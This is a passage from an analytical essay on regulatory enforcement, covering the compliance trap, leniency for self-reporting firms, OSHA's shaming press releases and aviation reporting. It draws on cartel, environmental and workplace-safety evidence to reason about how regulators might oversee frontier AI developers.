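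This is the compliance trap. A regulator can go easy on firms and change little. It can take more cases to court without moral argument, which returns it to the deterrence trap. Or it can keep insisting that the conduct is wrong and hope that firms agree before their political allies weaken the regulator. Parker thinks no enforcement technique resolves this, because the regulator needs outside support for the view that the offense is serious.

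Parker still wanted regulators to have high fines and criminal sanctions available, mainly to show firms that society takes the offense seriously. But Beaton-Wells and Parker later called the empirical case for criminalization thin in *Justifying criminal sanctions for cartel conduct*, and their Australian findings raised serious doubts about whether criminal sanctions deter cartels.

Parker also thought that regulators should refuse settlements in which a firm admits an offense only for the purposes of the proceedings. Parker's preferred model was the response of a company whose agents had deceived Indigenous people in remote communities into buying insurance. Senior executives traveled to meet the victims, apologized at a press conference, paid generous compensation and funded consumer education, so nobody at the company could plausibly deny responsibility afterward.

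Parker shows more convincingly that firms resented the ACCC than that they became less willing to comply. The evidence for the second claim is mostly what their lawyers and advisers said, and both had reasons to want a gentler ACCC. Some of the complaints were also exaggerated. Critics accused Fels of putting companies on trial in the media, but the legal scholar Karen Yeung found that only 12 percent of the ACCC's media releases were about continuing cases, and that most of those gave no opinion on the case. The trap may be real, but it does not seem to be permanent, since business attitudes to cartels had meanwhile changed a great deal within a generation and big business accepted a proposal to make cartels a crime.

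### What large companies reported

Parker and the political scientist Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen then surveyed Australia's largest businesses about the ACCC. Of the 2,321 companies, 999 replied between mid-2004 and mid-2005, shortly after Fels left.

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, describe two versions of the theory behind the enforcement pyramid. In the tit-for-tat version, the regulator gets tougher or relents in response to the firm's conduct. The restorative version is close to the reintegrative style. Nielsen and Parker measured both styles by asking firms how the ACCC had reacted to them during an investigation and how the firms had reacted in turn. The measures therefore capture what firms perceived, which may differ from what officials did.

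Nielsen and Parker found little sign that tit-for-tat enforcement was happening. Where it did happen, they found a little evidence that it changed firms' behavior as the theory predicts, but it did not change their attitudes. They found clearer evidence that the restorative style improved firms' attitudes, but none that it improved their behavior. A regulator that relies on respect alone could therefore earn the goodwill of an AI company's managers without getting them to do more safety testing.

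A second analysis of the survey, Parker and Nielsen's *The Fels Effect* (2011), is more encouraging about combining the two. Parker and Nielsen sorted companies by their overall opinion of the ACCC. The largest group, 46 percent, saw it as threatening and not very fair. Another 35 percent saw it as fair and accommodating but not much of a threat, and 19 percent saw it as both tough and fair. They then compared the groups on attitudes, such as a sense of duty to obey the law, and on what managers said they did to make sure the company complied.

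Companies that saw the ACCC as fair but unthreatening did the least to manage compliance, and their attitudes were no better than those of the companies that felt threatened. Companies that saw it as tough and fair did as much as the threatened group and had better attitudes, with a stronger sense of duty and less inclination to resist. When Parker and Nielsen looked at each opinion separately, the belief that enforcement was likely and severe predicted compliance work more strongly than any other opinion did. The belief that the ACCC was fair predicted less resistance but no additional compliance work.

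The nursing home studies found that the likelihood of detection had an effect but the severity of sanctions did not. The company survey combined the two in one measure, so it cannot show which mattered. A company's resources predicted its compliance work better than any of its opinions about the regulator did. The survey also relied entirely on companies' own answers. Good management might also lead a company both to handle compliance carefully and to take a balanced view of officials, without either causing the other.

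The survey also offers mixed evidence for the trap. Most companies rated the ACCC fairly well, even though famous chief executives were criticising it in the newspapers. Among companies whose opinion had changed after dealing with it directly, most thought better of it. Yet companies that had dealt with it in the previous six years were more inclined to resist it and to look for ways around the law. A regulator should probably not treat its loudest critics as typical of the industry, but a few hostile companies may be enough to get its leaders replaced.

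### Whether the trap applies to AI developers

Unlike the cartel members, developers of frontier AI have said publicly that their product could be catastrophic. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A regulator therefore does not have to persuade these companies that the harm is real. Wilson could argue that the transformer cartel had not cheated its customers, but a company that has warned of extinction will find it awkward to call a hidden safety failure a technicality. Officials can quote the company's warning back to it, which is close to the confrontation Parker recommends.

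However, companies can agree about the danger and still disagree about the rules. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. The cartel members had similarly mixed views. Most businesses thought price-fixing was wrong when they were its victims, and most favored competition in general, but they objected when the ACCC condemned their own conduct.

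Parker expected disputes about what compliance means to be common in the early years and decades of a regulatory regime, and AI regulation is only starting. Wilson's excuse was that he broke the law to protect Australian manufacturing, and an AI developer can similarly say that it cut a corner to stay ahead of a less careful rival or of China. People who believe that about themselves will probably take an accusation of recklessness as an insult. Developers can also afford to lobby. This worry fits a hypothesis in *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* (Gezelius, 2019) that tit-for-tat enforcement is more likely to work when regulators can bring law and morality into line.

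An AI regulator therefore seems likely to fall into the trap on some rules and not on others. Companies can sincerely disagree about details such as how large a model must be before a rule covers it. If officials treat violations of such rules as moral failings, they can expect the reaction the ACCC got. But hardly anyone defends lying to a regulator about a dangerous failure, and it is also hard to defend a company that breaks a safety promise it wrote itself. Officials could condemn such conduct loudly with much less risk of seeming unjust.

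The insurance case will be harder to copy because the insurance executives had to face particular people their agents had deceived. When a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, its executives have no victim to meet, and the regulator has to explain why a harm that did not happen still matters.

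## Reduced penalties for firms that report themselves

Robert Wilson, the transformer maker, cooperated with the ACCC and still got bad publicity. A firm considering whether to report its own violation has to weigh this risk as well as the fine. Many regulators encourage firms to come forward by offering leniency, which means reducing or waiving the penalty. Leniency combines elements of both enforcement styles, because it gives the firm a way back to good standing but appeals only to firms that fear punishment.

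### When reporting pays

Suppose a firm has discovered its own violation and nobody outside knows about it. Let *p* be the chance that officials will find out anyway, *F* the full penalty, *r* the reduced penalty for reporting, and *L* the cost of the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow once the facts come out. A firm that reports pays *r* + *L* for certain. A firm that stays silent pays *F* + *L* if officials catch it and nothing if they don't. If it cares only about its expected costs, it reports when

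*r* + *L* < *p*(*F* + *L*)

With a full penalty of 100 and a reduced penalty of 20, the choice depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Chance of detection | Lawsuits and publicity | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 20 | 30 | Report |
| 0.3 | 50 | 70 | 45 | Conceal |
| 0.6 | 50 | 70 | 90 | Report |

The basic model, which has no *L*, comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), which added self-reporting to the standard economics of law enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell identified two advantages of self-reporting: officials save resources because they do not have to detect the people who report, and those people face a certain sanction rather than an uncertain one.

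The discount also makes it cheaper to break the rule. In the first row, a firm planning a violation expects to pay 30 if it stays silent but only 20 if it confesses. Officials can avoid most of this loss of deterrence by setting the reduced penalty just below 30, so that reporting is still cheaper than silence. But they need a good estimate of their own chance of detecting the violation to do this, and they will rarely have one.

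In the second row, no discount makes reporting cheaper than staying silent. Even if officials waived the penalty, the firm would pay 50 by reporting and expect to pay 45 by staying silent. Officials could look harder for violations, since reporting becomes cheaper once the chance of detection passes 47 percent. They could also keep reports confidential, which lowers *L*, or punish concealment separately. If a firm caught hiding a violation had to pay an extra 84, reporting would again be slightly cheaper.

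Frontier AI developers are probably closest to the second row. Officials have few ways to discover an incident inside a laboratory, while a developer that reports one can expect bad publicity, worried customers and perhaps a lawsuit that uses the report as evidence. The model leaves out the fact that some people will report because they think they should. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker, although the engineer who wants to report and the lawyer who advises against it may weigh the consequences differently.

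### What companies confessed under the Audit Policy

Researchers have studied the leniency program that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run since 1995. It grew out of complaints that companies were punished for looking for their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes how the brewer Coors paid for a costly review of its Colorado operations and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed this, the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines for a violation it would never otherwise have learned of.

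After an experience like that, a company may decide not to look for problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico give the example of a firm that would rather not find out whether its smokestack scrubber is faulty, because discovering the fault would create documents and witnesses. The smokestack then keeps polluting, even though the scrubber may be cheap to repair. An AI developer faces the same temptation to skip tests for dangerous capabilities, because testing could put an alarming result in its files.

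Under its Audit Policy, the EPA divides a fine into two parts. One part recovers the money the company saved or earned by breaking the rule, and the other, the "gravity" part, punishes the violation. The EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it within 21 days, corrected it within 60 days, took steps to prevent a repeat and cooperated throughout. If the company found the violation some other way but met the remaining conditions, the EPA reduces the gravity part by 75 percent. The policy excludes repeated violations and violations that caused or may cause serious harm.

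The company still has to pay back what it gained. Otherwise, as Pfaff and colleagues point out, a firm that expected an inspection every December could switch off its scrubber in January, save money all year, and pretend to discover the problem in November.

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA cited these numbers as proof that its Audit Policy worked. Pfaff and colleagues coded the agency's files on Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 and compared the self-reported violations with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the self-reported violations but only 17.0 percent of those the EPA found.

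Fines, before any discount, are a rough measure of how serious a violation was. The average was $5,674 for self-reported violations, $17,800 for those the EPA handled in its own administrative courts, and $527,236 for those it took to federal court. Self-reported violations drew smaller fines than administrative ones under nearly every individual law, so the difference is not only because companies reported violations of milder laws. One EPA newsletter described 600 disclosed violations, all by a single telephone company, GTE. In 511 of them, GTE had failed to tell state and local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The other 89 were missing spill-prevention plans for diesel fuel.

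The pattern has lasted, though perhaps in a weaker form. According to the National Law Review, more than 10,000 entities have now disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, and about 55 percent of the violations fall under the law that requires firms to tell authorities about hazardous chemicals. The same law accounted for 72 percent in the 1990s files.

The design of the discount probably explains part of this. Let *x* be the share of the fine that the EPA will waive. A company that confesses pays *F*(1 − *x*), and one that stays silent expects to pay *pF*, so confessing is cheaper when

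*x* > 1 − *p*

GTE saved only $52,264 by breaking the rules, while the gravity part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98 percent of the total. Confessing therefore made sense for GTE if it saw even a 3 percent chance that the EPA would find out. For a company whose savings make up two-thirds of its fine, confessing would make sense only if it thought detection was more than 67 percent likely. The offer is thus most attractive to firms that gained little by breaking the rule, usually those that forgot some paperwork. A developer that skipped a month of safety testing to beat a rival to market may have gained a great deal, and a discount like the EPA's would do little to make it confess.

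### Whether threats make firms confess

If the model is right, firms should confess more when they think officials are watching. The sociologist Jodi Short and the business scholar Michael Toffel tested this with several years of data on facilities that could use the Audit Policy. In *Turning Themselves In* (2005), an early draft of their 2008 paper *Coerced Confessions*, they found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if officials had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Larger facilities and those the EPA had singled out for extra scrutiny also disclosed more. Short and Toffel concluded that cooperative programs can complement coercive enforcement but cannot replace it.

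Fear may be only part of the explanation. An inspection also prompts managers to look for problems, and some may have reported more because they had found more. Other research on the Audit Policy found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions increased its use, so the link between enforcement and self-reporting is plausible but unsettled.

By 2001 about half the American states had given companies some protection for environmental audits. Some granted immunity from penalties, which lowers *r*, and others let companies keep audit documents out of court, which lowers *L*. Short and Toffel found some evidence that immunity encouraged disclosure, but none that protecting documents did. This is slight evidence against the idea that promising confidentiality would get AI developers to disclose more. However, companies may have thought a state's promise was worthless because federal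 officials could also pursue them, and the EPA had threatened to take regulatory authority away from states whose protections went too far.

Accounting provides a contrary case. Pfarrer and colleagues followed more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, 170 of which voluntarily corrected their published earnings and so disclosed past wrongdoing. Companies were more likely to do this under informal pressure from other firms in their industry, and less likely to do it in response to formal sanctions from regulators. This may be because a company that admits to false accounts risks shareholder lawsuits whatever the regulator does, so *L* is large. Seeing regulators punish others may then lead a company to keep quiet. The finding about peers fits Braithwaite's emphasis on the opinion of people close to the offender, and it suggests that a few AI developers reporting openly might persuade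 the rest more effectively than another fine would.

### Whether the firms that confessed improved

Companies that used the Audit Policy also committed to monitoring their own compliance, but promises like this are often worth little. Most of the studies that Toffel and Short reviewed found that joining a self-regulation program had little connection with better performance, and some programs required almost nothing of their members. Performance Track, an EPA program, gave its members motivational posters, flags, vehicle signs and draft letters of congratulation for their governors to sign, regardless of the members' later results.

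Reporting its own violation is harder for a company than hanging up a poster, so it may reveal more about the company. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators meanwhile shifted their attention to other firms, and Toffel and Short judged that the self-reporting firms had earned this relief.

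Toffel and Short (2008), in an earlier version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that joined had, on average, fewer of the abnormal events that release toxic pollution. But they found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean past records, and no such evidence among those with a history of problems. Inspectors seem to have noticed the difference, since they gave the facilities with clean records an "inspection holiday" and did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of the others.

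In a companion study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when companies keep their promises, using a sample of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor records were again significantly less likely to follow through.

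A recent enforcement action may get a company to confess, but a promise it makes under an explicit threat is less likely to hold. Heavy surveillance without a specific threat worked best, which resembles the nursing home finding that the chance of detection affected managers but the severity of sanctions did not. None of these studies assigned companies to the program at random, so the managers who chose to confess may have already decided to clean up. That matters less to a regulator deciding whom to trust than it would to a scientist, because a confession from a company with a good record is useful information whether or not it caused the improvement. A confession deserves much less credit if the company has misled officials before.

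### Why cartel members race to confess

Competition authorities offer a bigger reward for confessing. The US Department of Justice grants amnesty to a cartel member that exposes the cartel, and many other countries have copied the program. Only the first company to confess gets the full benefit, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

In the disclosure model, even a small chance that another member will confess first can make confessing the cheaper choice. If a company has a 30 percent chance of detection and would then face a penalty of 100 and lawsuits costing 50, its expected cost of staying silent is 45. Confessing would cost it 50 even with a complete waiver of the penalty, because it would still face the lawsuits. But if it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that another member will confess first, its overall chance of exposure rises to 37 percent and its expected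 cost of silence rises to 55.5, so confessing becomes cheaper. The other members can make the same calculation, and each has more reason to confess quickly once it realizes this.

The number of cartels that leniency prevents is hard to measure because nobody can count the ones that remain secret. If a program works, the number of exposed cartels should rise at first as members confess, then fall as fewer companies risk forming new ones. But the number would also fall if the surviving cartels got better at hiding. Members may also wait to confess until their cartel is already collapsing, in which case the authority wins a case without stopping much harm.

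An AI developer acting alone does not have to race its rivals to report a failed safeguard, because they do not know about failures inside its systems. Even if an authority copied the whole antitrust program, including amnesty, the developer would weigh the same considerations when deciding whether to report. Companies could race to report only if two or more of them shared a secret, such as an agreement to hide a flaw that affected all their models.

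Employees are the nearest substitute for the other cartel member. Angelucci and Han ask whether authorities should reduce sanctions when a firm's employees report misconduct. They observe that leniency for companies often also covers the employees involved, but that leniency schemes for employees who report on their own are rare. An executive who thinks an engineer might report a hidden incident has a reason to report it first. But the company may respond by telling fewer people about incidents or writing less down. Pfaff and colleagues list disgruntled employees among the reasons firms avoid auditing themselves.

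### The Justice Department's policy in 2026

The Justice Department now makes a similar offer for corporate crime in general. On March 10, 2026, it announced its first department-wide policy on self-disclosure in criminal matters, according to *DOJ's 2026 Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), by the law firm Clark Hill. The department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates fully, and puts things right promptly and appropriately, unless there are aggravating circumstances.

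For a company that qualifies, the criminal penalty for confessing therefore falls close to zero, but shareholders, customers and other authorities can still sue. Those authorities may run leniency schemes with separate conditions. McDermott's *What healthcare entities should know before self-disclosing*, an alert from another law firm, compares the department's incentives with a separate disclosure protocol for health companies and calls the decision "a thorny challenge". A firm that has to hire lawyers to compare two leniency schemes may well delay reporting.

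The Justice Department's policy probably matters little for ordinary breaches of AI safety rules. A developer that files an incident report late, for example, will usually face a civil penalty. The policy would matter more if the developer's staff had committed a crime, such as lying to federal officials about the incident. The exception for aggravating circumstances also makes leniency least certain for companies with the most serious misconduct to report.

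### Trivial confessions and serious secrets

Critics object that leniency rewards trivial confessions and helps firms hide serious violations. The Audit Policy evidence strongly supports the first claim, but the second is more speculative. Pfaff and colleagues suggest that a firm might report 600 paperwork violations to the EPA to keep local officials busy and satisfied while a real hazard goes unnoticed, but they do not identify a company that did so. The later finding that firms that reported themselves improved, at least if they had clean records, is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-reporting is mostly a trick.

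Honest confessions of trivial violations could still do harm by taking up officials' time. Pfaff and colleagues compare the EPA to a prosecutor who has less time for homicides because he must answer every minor confession from the neighborhood. The EPA has since partly remedied this by having companies file through an online system, which, according to the National Law Review, acknowledges many disclosures automatically. Officials screen these for crimes and imminent hazards. They decide whether a company deserves a reduced penalty only if they later consider taking action against it.

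A bigger problem is that the EPA's rules discourage the reports the agency most wants, because they give no discount for violations that may cause serious harm. Under the same rule, an AI developer would get no discount for reporting that its filter against biological weapons requests had failed for a weekend, even if nobody had exploited the failure. Other developers need to hear about such incidents, and aviation's reporting programs were built around near misses like these. An AI regulator could greatly reduce the penalty for a dangerous failure that a company reports before anyone is harmed, and keep the full penalty for one that it hides.

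Even then, officials should not judge the scheme by how many reports it brings in. Work by the resource economist James Murphy suggests that when firms have to pay to find out whether they are complying, a policy that induces many disclosures leads to worse environmental quality. AI developers also have to pay for tests before they know what to disclose. If a regulator rewards the number of reports, a company may report many missed deadlines while cutting back on its search for more serious violations.

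## Workplace safety inspections and press releases in the United States

Most of the evidence so far compares firms that officials chose to treat differently, or firms that chose whether to confess. Research on workplace safety in the United States comes closer to an experiment. In California, officials randomly chose some workplaces to inspect. Elsewhere, a federal agency issued press releases about fines that reached a threshold, usually $40,000. An employer fined $41,000 probably runs its business much like one fined $39,000. Both programs provide good evidence about violations and injuries, but much less about whether employers became more honest.

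### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency picks some of its inspections at random from industries with high injury rates. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces' injury rates fell by 9.4 percent and their injury costs fell by 26 percent. The inspections had no detectable negative effect on employers' jobs, sales, credit ratings or survival.

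The true effect on injury rates could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 18 percent. A study of this size could also have missed a small loss of jobs. Still, the result is evidence against the complaint that safety inspections ruin businesses.

The study does not settle what attitude an inspector should take, because it measured the combined effect of looking around, pointing out hazards, ordering repairs and often imposing a fine. The Australian nursing home research did measure inspectors' attitudes, but inspectors could not be assigned at random.

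### How a threshold created an experiment

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cannot visit most of the workplaces it oversees. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections, covering less than 1 percent of the 8 million workplaces under their rules. Publicity was a cheap way to reach the rest. In 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. David Michaels, then the head of OSHA, called the releases "regulation by shaming".

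Some OSHA regions had already been issuing press releases about penalties. In April 2009, after an inspector imposed $73,275 in penalties on a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, OSHA issued a release that began by suggesting the plant was not committed to protecting its workers, then described missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day. The release criticized the employer's character as well as its violations, which is closer to stigmatizing than to the respectful disapproval Braithwaite recommends.

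Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold to estimate what the releases achieved. The economist Matthew Johnson, who had also worked on the California study, compared what inspectors later found near workplaces whose penalties fell just above the threshold and near those whose penalties fell just below it. In simplified form, the model is

*Y* = *a* + *g* × *D* + *f*(penalty − threshold) + *e*

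*Y* is the number of violations that inspectors later find at a neighboring workplace. *D* is 1 if the original penalty reached the threshold and 0 otherwise. The function *f* accounts for any separate effect of the penalty's size, *a* is a constant, and *e* is the error. The number of interest is *g*, the sudden change in violations at the threshold.

Comparing workplaces just above and just below the penalty threshold for a press release only works if employers cannot arrange for their penalties to fall just below it. OSHA had not announced the threshold publicly, and its officials told Johnson that inspectors calculate penalties by a set method that ignores it. Penalties did not bunch on either side, and workplaces just above and just below had similar records and were about equally likely to have a union. Heese and Leonelli (2025) add in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee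 Whistleblowing* that the policy brought no new rewards or protections for whistleblowers, so researchers can separate the effect of publicity from that of other reforms.

OSHA's regional offices did not follow the rule strictly. For the neighboring workplaces that Johnson studied, a penalty above the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points, and it reduced later violations by an average of 0.40. Since only about a quarter of these penalties led to an additional release, the effect of each release must have been about four times larger:

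−0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ −1.7 violations

### What happened at other workplaces

Inspectors normally found about 2.3 violations at the neighboring workplaces (those in the same sector and within 5 kilometers), so a drop of 1.7 is a 73 percent reduction. The estimate covers inspections over the next three years. Johnson's margin of error implies a true drop of about 0.4 to 2.9 violations, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The upper figure is more than these workplaces had on average.

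The effect weakened with distance but did not disappear. The drop was about 0.8 violations when Johnson included all workplaces within 25 kilometers, and about 0.7 within 50. Repeat or willful violations and the most hazardous ones also fell, so employers were not fixing only trivial problems. Serious accidents fell too, which Johnson measured by counting the inspections OSHA opened after a death or the hospitalization of at least three workers.

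Johnson's best-known figure is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. A release can do this because many employers read about it, while an inspection mainly affects the workplace the inspector visits. In slides from 2022, Johnson reported that employers within 50 kilometers improved 75 percent as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected every one of them. In a 2017 draft, Johnson had estimated at least 40 inspections and called that figure conservative. The number evidently depends a good deal on the assumptions, but even 40 inspections would be a large effect for a one-page release.

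The releases seem to have worked largely through employees. In areas with strong unions, a release reduced violations within 10 kilometers by about 1.8, while in areas with weak unions Johnson found no effect. Employers may also have learned which rules OSHA prioritized, but this is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because violations of other rules fell by as much as violations of the rules the publicized workplace had broken.

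Johnson thinks employers were avoiding costly demands from their workers. In *Shaming and Compliance*, the criminologist Judith van Erp suggests employers may instead have wanted to stay on good terms with their workers. She compares the result with the Australian nursing homes, where managers cared about bad press only as much as it mattered to their professional peers, family, neighbors and friends. The deterrence account and Braithwaite's theory can both explain Johnson's finding, because they allow for people fearing the reaction of those they deal with every day.

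### What happened at the workplace OSHA named

Publicity could discourage violations across an industry while making the named employer resentful. Johnson also has some evidence on the named employers, though it is weaker. Later inspections of workplaces whose penalties had crossed the threshold found 1.4 fewer violations than the usual 2.5. However, many of these inspections followed a complaint or an accident, and publicity may change how often people complain. When Johnson left out inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents, the drop shrank to 0.6 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

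These findings give some support to harsh publicity, because the named employers may have improved and nothing suggests that they got worse. The Australian nursing homes did get worse after visits from hostile inspectors.

But counting violations does not measure candor. A manager whom OSHA has embarrassed in the local newspaper might fix the guardrails but never again mention a hazard that an inspector has overlooked. This manager would look like a success in Johnson's data. OSHA can tolerate this because an inspector can see a missing guardrail without anyone's help. A regulator of AI developers might never notice that staff had stopped volunteering information.

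### When naming and shaming fails

Van Erp concludes from a review of the research that shaming often improves compliance, but mainly among people who care about their reputation and regard the rule as legitimate. Shaming also seems to work better as a threat than as a punishment. After Slovenia decided to publish the names of businesses and self-employed people with large tax debts, these debtors reduced their debts by 8.5 percent before the first list appeared. Yet 96 percent of the businesses on the first list were still on the second. Some may have been unable to pay, but they also had less reason to pay once their names were public.

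A study of Slovenia's public list of tax debtors recommended that officials warn debtors and give them time to settle before naming them. A regulator of AI developers could likewise tell a company privately what it intends to publish and when, and what the company would have to fix first. This would keep the threat of publicity while giving the company a chance to repair the harm before its reputation suffers.

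The amount of money at stake also matters. In an experiment in three American states, researchers wrote to people with tax debts and threatened to tell their neighbors. The threat made people who owed up to $2,500 more likely to pay, but not people who owed more. A frontier AI developer that could lose billions by delaying a model resembles the larger debtors.

Public attention also fades. Companies cut toxic emissions by half in the ten years after the United States began publishing how much each plant released, but the improvement leveled off as the volume of data grew and public interest declined. Investors may not care much in the first place. According to studies that van Erp cites, share prices fall after accounting fraud but not after environmental offenses or human rights violations, which harm people other than the shareholders. An AI developer's share price might or might not fall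 after a failed safety test, depending on whether investors expect the failure to cost the company money.

### Why combinations of measures do better

Every OSHA press release followed an inspection and usually accompanied a large fine, so Johnson's study does not show the effect of publicity alone. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis of research on a wider range of measures against corporate crime. Single measures had weak or inconsistent effects, and punishment alone did not reliably reduce offending. Regular inspections combined with some education or cooperation looked more promising. Offending fell most clearly in studies where authorities used several measures together.

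The review relates this to the enforcement pyramid, on the grounds that different managers respond to different measures. That is plausible, but pooled results cannot confirm it, because firms that face several measures also face more enforcement in total, and the amount may matter as much as the mix. Most of the underlying studies were also not experiments. The review supports having a range of measures available but gives little guidance on which to use first.

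### Publicity about AI developers

Much of what made OSHA's press releases effective is missing in AI. One release had as much effect as 210 inspections because it reached many employers that OSHA would otherwise never have visited. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and a regulator with enough staff could inspect all of them. They also watch each other closely, so they are unlikely to need a press release to learn that the regulator has started enforcing a rule.

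OSHA's releases also gave the public new information. Few people in Gainesville, for example, could otherwise have known about the wiring in the poultry plant. By contrast, journalists and campaigners already write constantly about the faults of AI developers, and some publish grades. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. These changes do not show whether the grades influenced the companies, which might have improved or slipped without them.

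Companies can also dispute the standard. Mistral, which came last, publishes its models for others to download and adapt. It told the news site Axios that the index penalizes this approach and that its customers can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). OSHA faced fewer such disputes because its releases described cases where an inspector had personally seen violations of published rules.

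A regulator could still publish specific findings that campaigners cannot, because it can obtain internal test results and incident logs through an information request. A press release stating that a company had known for six weeks about a broken safeguard would be news even among the many existing criticisms of AI developers. It would also lose the regulator some goodwill, particularly if the company had handed over the logs voluntarily.

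The evidence on employees is more encouraging. Johnson found that publicity worked where workers had bargaining power, and AI researchers have plenty because they can resign and find another job quickly. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that his resignation made headlines around the world and that he later joined a protest outside the company's headquarters. Johnson suggested in an article for the American Economic Association that social media might partly fill the role that unions and local newspapers used to play, and mentioned Google employees who had used it to publicize bad practices. Nobody has tested whether a regulator's press release would strengthen the position of AI employees in the same way.

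### "Not a safe AI company"

Campaigners have already tried to attach a damaging label to one developer. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power". The signatories included AI safety researchers, Nobel laureates and people who want AI developed as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the organizers' own newsletter, reported more than 1,000 signatories by November 24.

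In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) sets out the Center's three charges against Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic warns of the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting this work to investors as a core advantage. The second is that in February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments it had written for itself, by dropping its unilateral promises to pause. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

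Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) adds that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, and that it refused to back a California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions. Whether that weakened the bill depends on one's view of those provisions. The Center does not accuse Anthropic of breaking a law in any of its three charges.

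Anthropic answered its safety critics in general terms and did not address the three charges. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. The spokesperson added that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center.

The statement condemns the company as well as its conduct, and does not say what Anthropic could do to lose the label. One signatory, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, did suggest something. He said that if Anthropic was serious about safety, it should stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too. That would require Anthropic to give up a great deal, but the suggestion is at least specific.

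Nobody has measured whether *The MisAnthropic Statement* changed what Anthropic or any other developer does. Johnson's results are a poor guide to its effect because these campaigners had no power to inspect or fine anyone. The lesson for other firms is also less clear. An employer who read about the poultry plant could avoid the same treatment by obeying the safety rules. The statement accuses Anthropic's rivals of joining the same race, but singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. A rival could reasonably conclude that the easiest way to avoid such criticism is to make fewer promises about safety.

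A developer might also respond to bad publicity by publishing less. Much of the Future of Life Institute's evidence comes from Anthropic's own essays, its prospectus and a public comment by its head of alignment. Securities law would still require a listed company to disclose serious risks to investors, but most of what developers publish about the dangers of their models is voluntary. A regulator that publicizes violations could make developers less likely to withhold information by naming the specific breach and what would repair it, and by keeping its harshest language for facts the company tried to hide.

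## Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

American aviation relies heavily on people reporting their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, has long promised not to punish most people who do. It also trusted Boeing's employees to check much of the company's own work. While developing the 737 MAX airliner, Boeing withheld information from the FAA about flight control software that later contributed to two crashes.

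### Protection for people who report mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

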